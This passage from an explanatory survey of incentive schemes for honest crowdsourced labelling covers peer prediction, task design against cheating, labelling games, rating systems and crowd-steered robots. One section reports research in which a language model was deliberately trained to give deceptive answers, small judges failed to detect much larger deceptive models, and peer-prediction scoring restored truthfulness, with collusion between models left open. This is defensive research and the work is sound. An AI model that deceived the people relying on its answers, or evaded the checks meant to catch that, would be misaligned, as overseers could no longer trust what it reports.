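| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 | Under 4% | All claimed gummy bears in 36% of games |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80 | None | More than half the players claimed almost at random |
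| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | None | 26% of players always claimed M&M's by the end |

Version 2 is output agreement, which pays players $1.50 if their answers match and 10 cents otherwise. Players probably settled on gummy bears because these were slightly more common, at 55% of the sweets. Some said afterwards that they had deliberately coordinated on the more likely sweet.

The researchers designed versions 3 and 4 to discourage players from all making the same claim. This worked, but it didn't make the players honest. In version 3, a player earned the most by making the same claim as some of the other players but not all of them, and many players apparently never found a strategy they liked.

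In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, although they had nothing to gain by it. Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty is about as easy as strategic behaviour, perhaps because seeing a payment table leads people to look for a strategy.

This is good evidence that people find the dishonest equilibria, but weaker evidence about paid labelling. Players already knew which sweet they had, so honesty took no effort. Labelling a real comment honestly requires reading it, and flat pay gives workers no reason to do that. The flat-pay players also couldn't see anyone else's claims, so the comparison changed both the pay and the chance to coordinate. Players kept the same partners throughout, while a labelling platform could give workers new partners for every task.

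Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule might do better, since it pays nothing when everyone makes the same claim. Version 4 gives some reason for doubt, because it also made that outcome unattractive, yet no group settled on honesty.

An earlier study by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, which asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had engaged in questionable research practices, had a better result. According to Gao, Mao and colleagues, those who answered under Bayesian truth serum admitted to more of these practices than the control group did. Few people would falsely confess to bad research, so the extra admissions were probably honest. The psychologists also had less opportunity to game the payments than the Halloween players, who could watch one another's claims for 20 rounds. Still, the higher rate doesn't show that the psychologists understood the formula, since they may just have believed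 that honesty would pay.

There is little other evidence. Garcin and Faltings (2014) report in *Swissnoise* that in online opinion polls, peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Lehman (2024) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for encouraging truthful answers and found only limited and generally weak evidence that they work. Most are so complex that researchers struggle to explain them to participants, which makes them hard to test.

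### Scoring against the whole crowd and adjusting the pay

Comparing a worker with a single partner ignores most of the labels the requester has collected. In *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2018) instead score each answer against an estimate of the truth based on everyone's labels. They also use reinforcement learning to decide how much to pay.

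The estimate resembles Dawid and Skene's, but the program draws many possible sets of true labels instead of refining one:

1. Assign a random label to every task.
2. Take one task and calculate how probable each label is, given all the workers' answers and the current labels of the other tasks. Draw a new label with those probabilities.
3. Do the same for every other task, then save the complete set of labels.
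4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about a thousand times and discard the early sets, which still depend on the random start.

A worker's score for an answer is the share of the saved sets that contain the same answer. The payment is

pay = a × (score − 0.5) + b

where b is a fixed base and a sets how much the score matters. Hu and colleagues show that, with enough tasks and sufficiently accurate workers, honest effort is an equilibrium if a is greater than c/(p − 0.5). This is the effort condition from the first section with a check on every answer and coin-tossing as the alternative. For the 80%-accurate worker whose effort costs 4 cents, a has to exceed 13 cents, compared with 22 cents under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. The difference arises because the pooled estimate is nearly always right, while a single partner is wrong one time in five.

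The requester seldom knows c or p, so the program uses reinforcement learning, with the payment as the action. It chooses a value of a, collects a batch of labels, estimates their accuracy and subtracts the payments from the value of that accuracy. Over many batches, it learns which value of a gives the best results, given how workers responded before.

The program has no access to the true labels, so it depends on a realistic estimate of the workers' accuracy. When Hu and colleagues replaced some of the real labels in a language dataset with random ones, two standard methods, including one of the same type as Dawid and Skene's, overestimated the accuracy of very noisy labels by as much as 45 percentage points. The sampling method had a much smaller error. A program that relied on such an overestimate could cut workers' pay and fail to detect that the labels it received were worthless.

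They then tested the payments on ten simulated workers, who were right 90% of the time when they tried. Rational workers always chose the strategy that paid best. "Quantal response" workers chose better-paying strategies more often, but not always. A third kind gradually shifted towards strategies that had paid well before. The table shows the requester's total benefit, after payments, for the learned policy and two benchmarks.

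| Payment policy | Rational workers | Quantal response workers | Gradual learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value of a | 27.6 | 21.0 | 11.7 |
| Learned by the program | 27.2 | 21.0 | 15.7 |
| Best schedule found by trying 16,384 | 27.8 | 21.3 | 17.5 |

Adapting the pay helped only with the gradual learners, raising the requester's benefit by about a third. The other two kinds of worker respond to a given payment the same way every time, so a requester who found the right value of *a* could keep it.

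In another simulation, payments varied less than under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and depended almost entirely on the worker's own accuracy. This would address the complaint that a careful worker can lose money because of a careless partner.

It is uncertain whether the method would work with people. The program needed up to 2,800 batches of 100 tasks to find a good policy, and the results in the table come from policies trained on 14,000 batches. Few labelling projects are that large, and real workers might leave or talk to each other while the program tested bad payments. The method also assumes that most workers are honest. If a coordinated group controls the pooled estimate, as the two colluders did in the earlier example, the payments will reward the group and penalise everyone who disagrees with it.

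### Comparisons of chatbot replies

Preference labels don't fit the multi-task rule well, because comparisons are connected. Someone who prefers reply A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C, so the three comparisons aren't independent samples of the same kind of task. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this connection to set payments.

Suppose a worker says that A is better than B. The requester finds two other workers, one who compared A with a third reply, C, and one who compared B with C. The first worker earns a bonus if C beat B and pays an equal penalty if C beat A. If A is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. For example, if all workers judge perfectly and C is equally likely to be the best, the middle or the worst of the three, C beats B two times in three and A one time in three. On average, an honest answer therefore earns a third of the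 bonus, a false one loses the same amount, and a random one earns nothing.

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive amount by reporting their real preferences, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. Nobody was paid, so the test shows that the rule would reward honesty in this group, but not that it would lead people to answer honestly. The researchers had also chosen similar people, all women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than five minutes on their rankings.

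The rule assumes that people broadly share the same tastes. An early adopter of new technology who prefers the more innovative of two phones may earn more by misreporting her preference if the other two workers want cheap and reliable phones. Chen, Feng and Yu expect the assumption to hold for the quality of chatbot replies but perhaps not for political opinions. But developers do ask people about politically sensitive replies.

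Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) return to paying for plain agreement in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*. Each worker ranks several items and is paid according to how many pairs they and one randomly chosen peer put in the same order. If the two rank four replies and agree on five of the six pairs, each gets five sixths of the maximum payment.

This avoids the problem with lopsided answers because, before anyone reads the replies, either order of a pair is equally likely. In a broad class of standard ranking models, honest workers are more likely to agree than disagree on every pair, whatever else they have noticed. If a worker's peers are honest, honesty then meets the stronger requirement of Zhang, Pennock and Xu, so it's also best for workers who dislike risk. The rule performed well in tests on simulated rankings and the sushi data. Workers could still match perfectly by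 copying the order on the screen. The requester can prevent this by shuffling the replies for each worker, but that doesn't stop workers from ranking the replies by length.

Researchers also apply peer prediction to answers from AI systems. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) scores AI-written reviews of research papers by how much information they share with other reviews of the same paper, without treating any review as correct. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, go further and use such scores to train language models. Their method asks a small model, the "expert", to predict one model's answer with and without seeing another's:

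score = log(probability with the other answer) − log(probability without it)

The score goes to the model whose answer the expert saw. If that answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, the model scores log(2) = 0.69. A truthful, informative answer should help the expert more than a misleading one, even if the expert couldn't have answered the question itself.

To test this, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than asking a judge with 7 billion parameters to rate the answers directly. In a separate test, such judges did worse than chance at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction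 still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Peer prediction takes about two to three times as much computing as a judge of the same size.

The proofs cover a model that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion largely to future research. In the training experiment, only one of the four models that supplied answers had instructions to deceive. Language models trained on similar text may also share misconceptions. If they do, one model's mistake would earn a good score because it would help the expert predict another model's mistake.

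## Designing tasks and games so that cheating saves no effort

The payment rules described so far try to make careful answers earn more. A requester can also change the task so that carelessness saves less. In the effort condition, c is the extra cost of care:

c = cost of a careful answer − cost of the cheapest answer that might pass

In the first section's example, c was 4 cents, the requester checked one answer in ten, and the stake had to exceed $1. Suppose the requester redesigns the task so that even a plausible fake takes 3 cents' worth of effort. Then c falls to 1 cent, and a stake of just over 25 cents is enough. If faking takes more work than answering honestly, or if people enjoy the honest work, c is negative and the requester doesn't need a stake.

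### Wikipedia ratings that required some reading

In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (2008), Kittur, Chi and Suh paid workers 5 cents to rate a Wikipedia article on seven-point scales for qualities such as accuracy, neutrality and structure. Workers also had to describe what improvements the article needed. In two days, 58 workers supplied 210 ratings of 14 articles, which the researchers compared with ratings by experienced Wikipedia administrators.

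Nearly half the comments were useless. Some workers wrote "None", some praised the article instead of suggesting an improvement, and others pasted the same suggestion under every article. Almost a third of the ratings took less than a minute. In total, 58.6% of the ratings looked suspect because they came with a useless comment, took less than a minute, or both. Eight workers supplied 73% of those suspect ratings.

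For a second run, Kittur and colleagues kept the same articles and pay but added four questions before the rating. Workers had to count the article's references, images and sections, and summarize it in four to six keywords. They then rated its overall quality and explained their rating. The questions were meant to make a believable fake take as much effort as an honest answer, and to make workers familiar enough with the article to rate it.

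| | Plain form | Form with checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Useless or copied text | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Ratings that took less than a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time per rating | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Ratings per worker | 3.6 | 2.2 |

The drop in useless text is too large to be chance, but it may overstate the improvement. The first figure counts bad suggestions and the second counts bad summaries, and a good article is easier to summarise than to criticise. The researchers also ran the two forms one after the other instead of assigning workers to them at random. With only 14 articles, the higher correlation could easily be luck.

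The new form also made honest work slower. At 5 cents a rating, a worker taking the median time would earn $2 an hour on the plain form and 73 cents an hour on the new one. Some workers who wanted quick money presumably went elsewhere, so the redesign probably changed who took the task as well as how they did it. The requester benefits either way, but workers who leave may cheat on somebody else's task.

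Kittur and colleagues suggest that checkable questions also contributed to the improvement by leading workers to expect that someone would look at their answers. In the effort condition, this raises *a*, the share of answers that workers expect the requester to check.

The extra questions help most when answering them requires the same reading as the judgement. Asking for keywords works fairly well, but counting an article's images does little to help a worker judge whether it is neutral. For a pair of chatbot replies, a requester could ask which factual claims the two replies disagree on before asking which is better. However, a worker can now use a language model to answer that question in seconds, so faking again takes little effort.

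### Which tasks attract cheats

Eickhoff and de Vries (2012) compared two jobs in *Increasing cheat robustness of crowdsourcing tasks*. In one, workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search query, for 2 cents a judgement. In the other, they judged whether web pages were suitable for children of different ages and answered a short survey about guiding children's searches, for 5 cents. Each item went to at least five workers. The researchers counted a worker as cheating on a set of ten judgements if the worker disagreed with the majority on at least half of them or failed to notice which page wasn't in English.

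By this measure, 37.3% of workers cheated on the relevance task and 2.2% on the child-suitability task. Gold questions reduced the rates to 28.4% and 1.6%. Eickhoff and de Vries think that people who want money look for familiar, repetitive tasks, while people who want diversion prefer unusual ones. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in pay and difficulty, which could also have contributed.

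The next comparison changed only the grouping of the relevance judgements. When workers judged one page against ten queries, 28.4% cheated. The rate was 21.9% when they judged ten pages against one query, and 18.5% when both the page and the query changed every time.

The effort condition alone doesn't explain this result, because an honest worker has to open ten pages instead of one, while a worker who clicks at random can ignore them all. If anything, cheating saved more effort under the new arrangement. Eickhoff and de Vries argue that varied tasks look harder to automate and therefore less profitable. If so, the design worked mainly by deterring people who were looking for a job to exploit.

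Cheating was more common when the researchers offered ten or more tasks at once, and fewer new cheats joined a large batch as its remaining tasks ran out. A shortcut takes time to find, so it saves time overall only if the worker can use it often. If finding one takes ten minutes and it saves 30 seconds a task, the worker must use it on more than 20 tasks to save any time. A requester can therefore discourage cheats by splitting a big job into small batches and publishing them one at a time.

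Eickhoff and de Vries also compared these design changes with policing. They restricted the relevance task to workers with a 99% approval rate instead of the usual 95%, workers in the United States, or workers who had passed a trial task.

| Who could take the task | Cheats, one page and ten queries | Hours to finish | Cheats, varied pairs | Hours to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with 95% approval | 28.4% | 3.2 | 18.5% | 5.2 |
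| Workers with 99% approval | 26.2% | 3.8 | 17.7% | 7.6 |
| US workers only | 8.4% | 140 | 5.4% | 160 |
| Workers who passed a trial task | 19% | 145 | 12.2% | 144 |

The stricter approval rate hardly helped, much as the requesters in the Brexit study found. Varying the pairs reduced cheating about as much as the trial task did, but it added two hours, while the trial task added nearly six days. Restricting the task to the United States worked best, but it was slow and shut out most of the world's workers, including honest ones. Eickhoff and de Vries prefer better design for that reason. A requester who isn't in a hurry gets the cleanest data by combining the two.

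### Paying people to find a model's mistakes

Some tasks pay careless workers almost nothing. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2015) describes a system that challenges people to find examples that an AI model gets wrong. Suppose the model classifies web pages as hateful or harmless for advertisers. Participants submit pages and earn more for larger model errors, so the highest reward goes to a page that the model confidently misclassifies.

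Random submissions earn very little under such a rule. If the model misclassifies one page in a hundred with high confidence, someone who submits pages at random collects the top reward 1% of the time, while someone who understands what the model misses, such as hateful pages that contain no slurs, might collect it 20% of the time. Participants also find high-confidence mistakes that ordinary testing tends to miss. A requester who checks only the pages where the model has low confidence will never see them.

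Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost found that people discovered more of the model's errors this way than standard methods did, and many more of those where the model was confident. The errors also tended to form coherent groups, which suggests that the model had missed whole kinds of page.

The requester still has to establish the right category for each submitted page, or participants could earn money by claiming that the model's correct answer was wrong. Participants could also find one weakness and submit many versions of it. The submitted pages aren't a fair sample, so they can show how a model fails but not how often.

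### The ESP Game

A game can make c negative for people who enjoy it. The best-known labelling game is the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004 to collect words that describe pictures on the web. It works like this:

1. The game pairs two strangers at random and gives them no way to communicate.
2. Both see the same picture and type words for it, without seeing each other's words.
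3. When one player types a word that the other has already typed, both score points and move on to the next picture.
4. The game saves the matching word as a label for the picture.
5. It can then make that word taboo, so that later pairs who see the picture have to match on a different one.

*Systematic Analysis of Output Agreement Games* (Huang and Fu, 2012) reports that more than 13,000 people played the game in four months. The players had no financial reason to rush. But the game rewards agreement, and the easiest words to agree on aren't always the most useful.

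In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose*, Jain and Parkes (2008) model players who can settle for common words or make an effort to think of rarer ones. If the players want to match quickly, common words are the better choice, and neither player gains by being the only one to try harder.

Imagine two players labelling a photograph of a terrier on a beach. If one player thinks there is an 80% chance that her partner will type "dog" and a 20% chance that he will type "terrier", she should start with "dog". He reasons the same way, so "terrier" never becomes a label. If "dog" is taboo, the next pair might match on "beach" and the pair after that on "sand". Taboo words therefore lead to more detailed labels, but each new pair still looks for the most common word left, so it may take many pairs to get to "terrier".

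Jain and Parkes show that a different scoring method could lead players to coordinate on the rarer words instead. In this example, a match on "terrier" would have to earn more than four times as many points as a match on "dog".

Taboo words also give hints to players who don't look at the picture. If "dog" and "sand" are already taboo, "beach" is a good guess. Huang and Fu describe a robot built by Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber that played without any knowledge of the pictures. It used only the words that earlier players had agreed on and a statistical model of language, and it often matched human players. The three researchers concluded that players tend to produce obvious labels, and that high agreement doesn't make labels informative.

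The game's creators reported that its labels included at least 83% of the words that paid workers used for each picture, and that independent participants said they would use 85% of the labels. These figures show that the labels were accurate, but a generic label such as "dog" would also pass both tests.

### Points, partners and feedback

Huang and Fu tested which parts of such a game improve the labels. They paid 150 Mechanical Turk workers 5 cents each to rate how similar 20 pairs of sentences were in meaning, from 0 (different topics) to 5 (the same meaning). They gave each of the task's five versions to 30 workers. They counted a label as good if it was less than one point from the average of five earlier workers' answers.

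| Version | What workers saw | Good labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain form | Only the sentences and the scale | 59% |
| Feedback | How close each answer was to an earlier worker's | 62% |
| Feedback and partner | The same, apparently from a partner working at the same time | 64% |
| Feedback and points | Points for matching an earlier worker, and a leaderboard | 69% |
| Full game | Feedback, partner, points and leaderboard | 68% |

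The partner was simulated. The program showed a waiting page for a few seconds and then used an earlier worker's answers. Consecutive exact matches earned 5 points, then 10, then 15 each for the rest of the run, while answers more than one step apart lost 5 points.

Points improved the labels whether or not workers thought they had a partner. The other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Huang and Fu explain the result with a formula much like the effort condition. A worker tries if

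x − e + (5/6) × P × G > 0

Here x is the satisfaction of doing the task well, e is the effort it takes, G is the enjoyment of scoring a match, and P is the chance that the other player is trying. Two careful players always match in this model, and a random choice among six options matches one time in six, so 5/6 replaces p − g. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across workers, the share who try is 1 − e without points and (1 − e)/(1 − 5G/6) with them. For e = 0.5 and G = 0.3, points raise the share from 50% to 67%.

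The model assumes that anyone who doesn't try chooses at random, so it leaves out players who all give the same answer without reading.

The experiment also can't show that workers did better because they were having fun. The points came with penalties, so workers may have done better because they felt that someone was checking their answers. Huang and Fu found some support for this explanation, since the quality of a worker's labels was almost unrelated to the quality of the labels used to score that worker. They infer that workers tried harder because they knew they were being evaluated.

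The partner may have mattered more for motivation. When asked whether they would do the task again without pay, 2 of the 30 workers with the plain form said they would love to, compared with 7 who had points but no partner, 10 who had a partner but no points, and 11 who played the full game. The gap between the plain form and the full game is convincing, but the gap between points and a partner is only three people. Workers could also say yes without committing to anything, since nobody asked them to come back.

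### A game that people kept playing for nothing

*Quality through Flow and Immersion* (Eickhoff, Harris and colleagues, 2012) describes a game version of the relevance task. A keyword from a web page slides down the screen, and the player steers it into one of four buckets. One bucket shows the search query, two show unrelated topics and the last is for "other". Players score points for agreeing with other players, and the keywords fall faster after every ten answers. Workers earned 2 cents for the first of up to five rounds and nothing for the rest, and the study observed what they did when the pay stopped.

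Players went beyond the paid round in 70.9% of games, and almost 80% of players came back for another game. As a result, 83.7% of the game's 105,221 labels were unpaid. The researchers attributed 2.3% of the game's labels to cheats, compared with 13.5% on an ordinary form. They defined a cheat as someone who disagreed with the majority at least 67% of the time or, in the game, forged the code that proved a round was complete.

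Part of this difference comes from who supplies the most labels. On an ordinary form, workers who don't read can finish more tasks than anyone else, as they did in the Brexit study. In the game, unpaid rounds appeal mainly to people who enjoy playing, and their extra labels reduce the share that comes from cheats.

However, the game made each label less accurate. Single labels matched those of professional assessors 65% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary form. Accuracy fell from 72% in the first round to 54% in the fifth, as players had less time to think. An earlier version with no limit on rounds was worse, because players concentrated on surviving. But the game collected an average of 32 labels for each page and query, and pooling them raised accuracy to 82%. Collecting that many labels with the ordinary form might also have improved its accuracy, but would have cost far more.

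The whole set of game labels cost $27.74, which Eickhoff and colleagues present as a saving, but players earned only about 18 cents an hour, compared with $1.80 for workers who used the form. In a survey, those who preferred the game were younger and had higher incomes than those who preferred the form. The low pay seems fairer if players think of the game as leisure than if some of them came to the platform because they needed the money.

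### Ratings that affect the person who gives them

Honest answers can also be useful to the person who gives them. *Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the ratings that workers and requesters give each other. These ratings are usually inflated, because a bad one invites complaints and a false good one does the rater no harm. Workers' approval rates on Mechanical Turk are often above 97%, however good or bad their work is.

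Boomerang makes each rating affect what the rater is later offered. When a requester posts a new task, the workers that requester rated highly can take it first. The system opens the task to lower-rated workers only once the pace of work drops, for example to 30% of its peak. A requester who gives a careless worker top marks will therefore get more of that worker's careless work. Workers' ratings similarly affect the order of their own task lists, which put requesters they rated highly at the top and those they rated poorly at the bottom.

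To test whether this makes ratings more honest, Gaikwad and colleagues asked 35 requesters to rate workers on a three-point scale, with or without these consequences. The requesters then made ten private choices, each time picking the best of three workers. The researchers measured how many of these choices the earlier ratings predicted. They ran a similar test with 42 workers, who rated requesters.

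| | Ordinary ratings | Boomerang |
|---|---|---|
| Requesters' choices predicted, of 10 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Top marks given by requesters, of 21 | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| Workers' choices predicted, of 10 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Top marks given by workers, of 7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Requesters' ordinary ratings predicted their choices about as well as guessing, which would get 3.3 of the ten right. Boomerang's ratings were better but still failed to predict more than half the choices.

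Some of the improvement may come from the wording. The ordinary scale offered "I like this", "Default" and "I don't like this", while Boomerang's top mark was described as meaning that the worker would get early access and do a lot of the requester's work. This wording makes the mark's meaning clearer to requesters even if nothing happens afterwards. The consequences were also partly artificial. In the tests, which they call field experiments, Gaikwad and colleagues recruited the participants, showed requesters work collected beforehand and told workers about a second round of tasks that never took place. Long-term users might have more reason to rate honestly, or might stop paying attention to the consequences.

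Boomerang also shows workers how often a requester rejects work from people with ratings like theirs. Accepting everything may attract careless workers, while rejecting too much will drive good workers away. In a test with 12 requesters, those who knew about this display correctly accepted or rejected 78% of submissions, compared with 66% for the others. Requesters had good reason to care about their rejection rates, because in another test 40 workers did 75% of their tasks for requesters with rates of 3% or less.

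The method works only if the rater expects to return, since someone who posts a single task loses nothing by inflating the ratings. It could suit a chatbot that adapts to each user's ratings, because a careless rating would then worsen the replies that user gets later. It gives much less incentive to a worker who compares replies to other people's questions and will never use the finished chatbot.

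### Whether rewards displace interest

Paying people for a task might make them enjoy it less. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that AI developers rely too heavily on money and should use it sparingly, because rewards and tight control weaken people's own reasons for doing good work. They think this leads to a cycle in which workers lose interest and take shortcuts, and requesters respond with more rewards and control.

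Their main experimental evidence is a 1973 study by Lepper and others of preschool children who already liked drawing. Some were promised a reward for drawing and received it, some received an unexpected reward, and some received nothing. The children promised a reward later spent less of their free time drawing than the others, and judges rated their pictures slightly lower. One explanation is that people work out their motives from their own behaviour, so a child who has drawn for a prize may conclude that the prize was the reason. Another is that a promised reward makes a free choice feel like an obligation.

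Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where unpaid people write a lot of valuable text, and to research on the harm done by splitting work into tiny, repetitive pieces. They didn't run an experiment.

This evidence applies best to people who would have done the work anyway. A child who loves drawing can lose that interest, but few people label web pages in their free time. In the experiments already described, external rewards improved work on tasks like that. Workers found more spelling mistakes when Ho and colleagues offered a bonus for accuracy, and Huang and Fu got better labels by adding points. Players of the relevance game kept going after earning their 2 cents, so a small payment doesn't always destroy interest, although without an unpaid group nobody can tell whether they would have played even more for nothing. The comparison with Wikipedia is also weak, because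 its editors choose their own subjects, while a requester needs labels for particular items.

Santy and colleagues propose to stop managing each small task and instead build places where people produce useful data while doing something they care about. They consider games the most promising option. They also suggest giving contributors unannounced rewards afterwards, so that people don't take part for the reward. That might work once, but people who have received one surprise payment will probably expect another.

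No game in machine learning appears to have kept collecting data over the long term. The ESP Game and its successors didn't last. Scientific projects have done better, including Zooniverse, where volunteers classify galaxies, and Foldit, where players fold proteins. A game has to be fun and produce the labels a developer needs, and few AI researchers know how to design one. Games also attract some kinds of people more than others, which matters when the labels are meant to represent everyone's preferences.

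Unpaid contributors can also withdraw their goodwill. When Stack Overflow users learned that other companies would profit by training AI on their answers, some altered or deleted their posts in protest, and the site banned some of those who did. People who contribute because they care about a project may have more reason than paid workers to object when someone else uses their work for a purpose they dislike.

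## Volunteers who steer and train robots

A project can't motivate volunteers by withholding pay, so it has to give them another reason to do useful work. Robots make this easier because many people enjoy controlling one without pay, though they may also enjoy making it fall over. Volunteers voted on the robot's next move in one robotics project, invented commands and judged whether robots obeyed them in another, and operated the robot by hand in a third.

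### Steering by vote

BAMPFA's *Ouija 2000*, the Berkeley art museum's page on a 1999 artwork by Ken Goldberg, describes how internet users jointly controlled one industrial robot arm. The arm moved a planchette, the pointer on a Ouija board. *Remote collaborative control and direction*, a patent that covers both this kind of control and the later Tele-Actor project, explains how software can turn many people's wishes into one movement. Each participant moves a mouse, and its distance and direction from the centre of a small window count as a push. Every three seconds, a server adds up the pushes:

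command = push_1 + push_2 + … + push_n

Adding up the pushes removes much of the noise. Suppose everyone wants the arm to go right, and each person pushes it one unit to the right, with a random error of about one unit up or down. One person's push would typically be 45 degrees off course, while the combined push would be 11 degrees off with 25 people and 6 degrees off with 100, because the intended movements add up in full and the errors partly cancel. BAMPFA's page mentions the central limit theorem, a result about sums of many independent random quantities. If half of the 100 people leave, the arm slows down but is still only about 8 degrees off.

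*Collaborative control of robot motion* (Goldberg and Chen, 2001) studied how robust shared control is to error. As in a majority vote, deliberate sabotage does more harm than random error. If 20 of the 100 people push one unit to the left, the arm still goes right, at 60% of its former speed. But if those 20 hold the mouse at the edge of the window, five units from the centre, the total is 20 units to the left. The server could prevent this by counting only the direction of each push. The saboteurs would then need to outnumber the people who want to go right, but nobody could signal a strong preference.

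In Tele-Actor, which began in 2001, the crowd directed a person or robot carrying a camera through a remote place. The patent describes showing viewers a camera image with a question such as "Where should we go next?" and giving them about a minute to click on a spot in it. Software then groups neighbouring clicks, and the largest group determines the next move. If the actor can only move on a floor, the software ignores each click's vertical position.

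The patent also gives a measure of how strongly the crowd agrees on a goal:

agreement = (n/N) × (A/a)

Here, n of the N clicks fall on the goal, which covers an area a of a picture with area A. If 12 of 20 viewers click on a doorway that fills 5% of the picture, agreement is 0.6 × 20 = 12. Clicks scattered at random would give about 1. High agreement doesn't show that viewers chose well, because it will also be very high if someone in the chat persuades everybody to click on the same dustbin.

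Before a live event in San Francisco, Rhizome's *Who's In Control?* reported that viewers saw votes come in and could change their own, so they could easily follow one another. A few early votes might sway everyone else, which would reduce the benefit of asking many independent people. This matters less than it would for labels, since there is often no right answer to where a camera should go next.

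### Points for predicting the team

*Collaborative Tele-directing* describes an early interface for this kind of control that combined voting and chat with an economy. The patent explains how such an economy could give viewers a limited number of points and let them spend them to propose a goal, vote or change their vote. Viewers slowly get new points and can earn a bonus for proposing or backing the winning goal.

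Having to spend points on each vote discourages people from voting on everything, but the bonus for backing the winner also discourages votes for unpopular choices. Suppose a vote takes one point and backing the winner earns three. A viewer whose favourite has a 20% chance of winning loses 0.4 points on average by voting for it, while a vote for a goal with a 60% chance gains 0.8. According to the patent, different uses need different point economies. In a remote lecture, for example, it may be better to encourage every question, since even those that lose the vote can start a useful discussion.

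*Unsupervised scoring for scalable Internet-based collaborative teleoperation* (Goldberg, Song and colleagues, 2004) presents a way to score each player without a known right answer. As in unsupervised machine learning, the method looks for patterns in the inputs, and it bases scores on how players' choices cluster and how quickly they respond. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of players, so the method can keep up with a large audience.

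They applied it to a version of Twister, the party game in which players place their hands and feet on coloured spots until someone falls over. In Tele-Twister, two people played in front of a camera while online teams chose their moves. According to the Archive of Digital Art, a team had to find a move that was easy for its own player and hard for the opponent, and lost its turn if it couldn't reach a consensus. After each turn, every team member got a "leadership score" based on how quickly they had anticipated the team's choice.

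Rewarding members for backing the team's eventual choice early makes copying the majority much less attractive than a bonus for agreement alone would. Suppose, as a simplified rule, that a turn lasts 60 seconds and members earn a point for every second their vote has been on the eventual choice. Someone who waits 45 seconds and copies the majority earns 15 points. Someone who studies the position for 15 seconds, then picks the eventual choice 70% of the time and otherwise switches to it at the 45-second mark, earns 36 on average.

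But it still rewards predicting the team over finding the best move. If the team chooses "right hand red" half the time, a member who always starts with it and switches after 45 seconds when necessary earns 37.5 points, slightly more than a member who studies the position. The ESP Game has a similar weakness because its players do best by typing the obvious word. Tele-Twister at least gives players a reason to care about good moves, since a team that always chooses "right hand red" will probably lose.

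Sabotage was also possible. The game assigned people to teams automatically, and the organisers asked them to register but let them play as guests. Someone who wanted the red team to win could presumably keep logging in until they landed on the blue team, then split its vote.

Tele-Actor could also rely on people to prevent bad commands. The patent describes an operator who can write the questions and relay the crowd's decision to the actor, and who could therefore withhold it. A human actor can also object. *The Tele-Reporter*, which describes an extension of the project to live reporting, points out that a human agent, unlike a robot, can respond to the people giving directions.

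### Robots that learn whatever the crowd suggests

Josh Bongard's team at the University of Vermont let volunteers decide what robots should learn. Twitch Plays Robotics showed simulated robots on Twitch, a live-video website, where viewers typed commands and judgements into the chat. The team wanted robots to learn even commands that nobody knows how to define mathematically, such as "be interesting".

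The rules changed from one run to the next. *Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind* (Anetsberger and Bongard) describes the 2015 run, *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language* (Mahoor, Felag and Bongard, 2017) describes the 2017 run, and *Crowd grounding* (Matthews and Bongard) describes the 2019–2020 run.

| | 2015 | 2017 | 2019–2020 |
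|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 22 days | 31 days | 289 days |
| Participants | 424 | 550 | 1,058 |
| Choice of command | The most popular, every three minutes | The most popular, every three minutes | Random, favouring popular commands |
| Judgement | Does this robot obey? | Does it obey, and do you like it? | Which of two robots obeys better? |
| Reward | Seeing one's name on the screen | Points and a list of top scorers | Points that could unlock new surroundings for the robots |
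| Effect on the robots | None during the run | Decided which survived | Decided which survived |

In 2015, the robots moved at random and didn't improve, no matter how people voted. The team ended the run when hardly anyone was visiting. Still, the 7,503 judgements contained useful information. Anetsberger and Bongard trained a program to predict the crowd's response to "jump" from sensors that recorded when the robot touched the ground. It learned to associate less contact with more approval, as one would expect if viewers were judging jumps honestly, though nobody had paid or scored them for doing so.

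### Scoring commands by improvement

Version 2 of the project had a more elaborate reward system. Twitch Plays Robotics' *FAQs* explain that a user's score depended on how many "yes" votes other people gave under commands that the user had proposed or voted for. Users therefore couldn't raise their own scores by voting "yes", but they could by suggesting commands that robots were able to learn.

Commands had scores too, which depended on how fast their "yes" votes increased. "Be a robot" always gets a "yes", so its score stayed low. Mahoor and colleagues give this formula for the 2017 run:

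command score = (Y_2 − N_2) − (Y_1 − N_1)

Y and N are the numbers of positive and negative votes. The subscripts mark the first and second halves of the time between the first and last times anyone typed the command. If "jump" gets 5 "yes" and 15 "no" votes in the first half, then 15 "yes" and 5 "no" in the second, it scores 10 − (−10) = 20. If "be a robot" gets 20 "yes" votes in each half, it scores zero.

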